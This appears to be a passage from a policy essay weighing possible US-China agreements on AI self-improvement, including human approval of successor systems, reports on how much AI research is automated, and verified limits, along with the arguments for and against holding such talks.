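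Something similar could work for self-improvement, because the leaders' general statements are already close. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* quotes Xi's call in July to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and Bessent has spoken of keeping human judgment in command. A sentence about maintaining human control over the development of advanced AI would therefore commit neither government to much new. The two presidents could issue it at any meeting, perhaps even the one in Miami this month.

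A useful sentence in a US-China statement would have to mention successor systems and specify who approves them. OpenAI could probably accept that, since it wants its automated researcher to work under human supervision. Zhipu might find it awkward if the company really means to build a "fully self-training" model. In Washington, opponents of regulation would reasonably ask whether a promise to Beijing would become a rule for American companies, because a statement that changed nothing at home wouldn't be worth much.

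Beijing has asked the same question about the United States. The CCTV post demanded that Washington first prove its rules bind American companies, through investigations, published rules and third-party audits. The Center for American Progress thinks these demands are mostly met, since state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits from January 2028. That seems generous, because these are state measures and the federal arrangement for reviewing new models is secret.

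If both governments kept such a promise, an employee who refused to start an unreviewed run could cite it, and so could a legislator drafting a bill. But neither government could tell from outside whether the other was complying. Kimmel recalls that the 2015 agreement on cyber theft depended on "intent", which neither side trusted the other to judge. The word "approval" could cause the same problem. The precise version probably has to wait until an American president is willing to regulate AI companies, or until an accident persuades the current one to.

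### Telling each other how much AI does

Regular reports on the automation of AI research would show the trend before anything went wrong. Twice a year, each government might report what share of the AI research at its largest companies is led by AI systems, in broad bands such as under 10%, 10% to 50%, and above 50%. Exact figures would be more informative, but they would reveal to a rival how close a company was to a breakthrough.

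In July 2025, only China and the European Union required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their laws. But these rules mainly cover things that go wrong. IAPS has proposed a common standard for reporting the risks of models that companies use internally, and Washington could add automation figures to a similar standard.

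Chinese companies publicly disclose much less than American ones. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty companies and found that 60% of the American companies and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on new risks from their products. Chinese companies may tell their regulators more than they tell the public. Even so, American officials would have to take Beijing's figures largely on trust, whereas they could check their own companies' reports against press leaks and lawsuits.

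Companies in both countries would object, and neither government could supply the figures today without first requiring its companies to produce them, so this is mainly a question of domestic politics. Before the September talks, Washington floated a weaker idea: laboratories would "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks. The Center for American Progress calls self-policing insufficient. Wagman wants shared warning signs with enforceable brakes. Automation reports could supply the warning signs, but no one has yet agreed on the level that should trigger the brakes.

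### A verified limit

At the Brookings discussion, James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He said the countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. Kimmel also considers treaties unlikely in the near term, because China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating while it is behind, and may treat AI the same way.

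*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) is more hopeful about the politics, arguing that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. That is true in the toy game if leaders think the danger is high enough and believe the other side will hold back. At present, Trump doesn't seem to think the danger is that high, and neither government has a way to check whether the other is holding back.

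Verification technology needs more than a year of further work, particularly for research agents, which from the outside look like agents run by ordinary customers. A working group could start sooner. The Center for American Progress wants one on the pace of AI development, with officials, scientists and companies from both countries. The group could begin by asking what Beijing means by its proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. Few Chinese statements come closer to an offer to discuss limits, and Washington would give up little by finding out how serious it is.

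### The case against talking at all

Some American policymakers think that even the modest steps are a mistake. In Kimmel's summary of their view, China gives up very little in direct talks and gains from drawing them out, because the status quo continues in the meantime. Both governments may be content with this, because a dialogue makes a quarrelsome summit look productive, lets each leader appear responsible, and can delay binding rules. Critics also point to slow enforcement of China's earlier promises on trade and hacking. Others fear that cooperation would weaken the United States against its main rival.

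Delay does more harm in these talks than in most negotiations. If members of Congress put off a law on self-improvement because the presidents were already discussing it, talks that produced nothing would be worse than no talks. But there is no sign that this has happened yet, and Trump's opposition to regulation is enough to explain why there is no federal law.

Kimmel accepts many of the criticisms but answers that some risks affect both countries, and that the two sides can deal with export controls elsewhere. Before the May summit, Singer (2026) argued in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that talks could go better this time, despite past failures. UTS's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that AI safety serves US security and doesn't require the United States to trust China, share its best models or slow down. Kyle Chan said in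 October that approval from the top matters a great deal in China, where it signals that the government wants to engage.

Former officials offered a more hard-headed defence of dialogue in July. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, calling it a matter of "self-preservation". She said talks show Washington where Chinese AI is going and what has failed, and that without them the United States couldn't understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. This argument may persuade hawks, but it also gives Chinese officials good reason to say as little as possible, particularly in incident reports.

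### The case that small steps are too small

People who expect uncontrolled AI to be catastrophic have the opposite complaint. If MIRI is right about where superintelligence leads, a shared glossary and a better hotline would leave the two countries still racing towards catastrophe. Thorbecke, who is much less apocalyptic, also wants them to slow the race, and favours opening direct channels between companies and researchers.

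The likely timeline supports this complaint. Asia Society expects even the first arrangements to take one to two years. If the six steps had to be taken one after another and each took only a year, a verified limit would be in place at the end of 2032. Chan and colleagues extrapolate that AI will be handling research projects of several months by mid-2028.

But most of the steps don't have to wait for each other. The US government could require automation reports from American companies without China's agreement, and engineers in both countries could work on verification while diplomats argued about definitions. MIRI collects encouraging statements by Chinese leaders, which suggests that it sees some point in talks, but it objects to talks that treat a better hotline as the goal.
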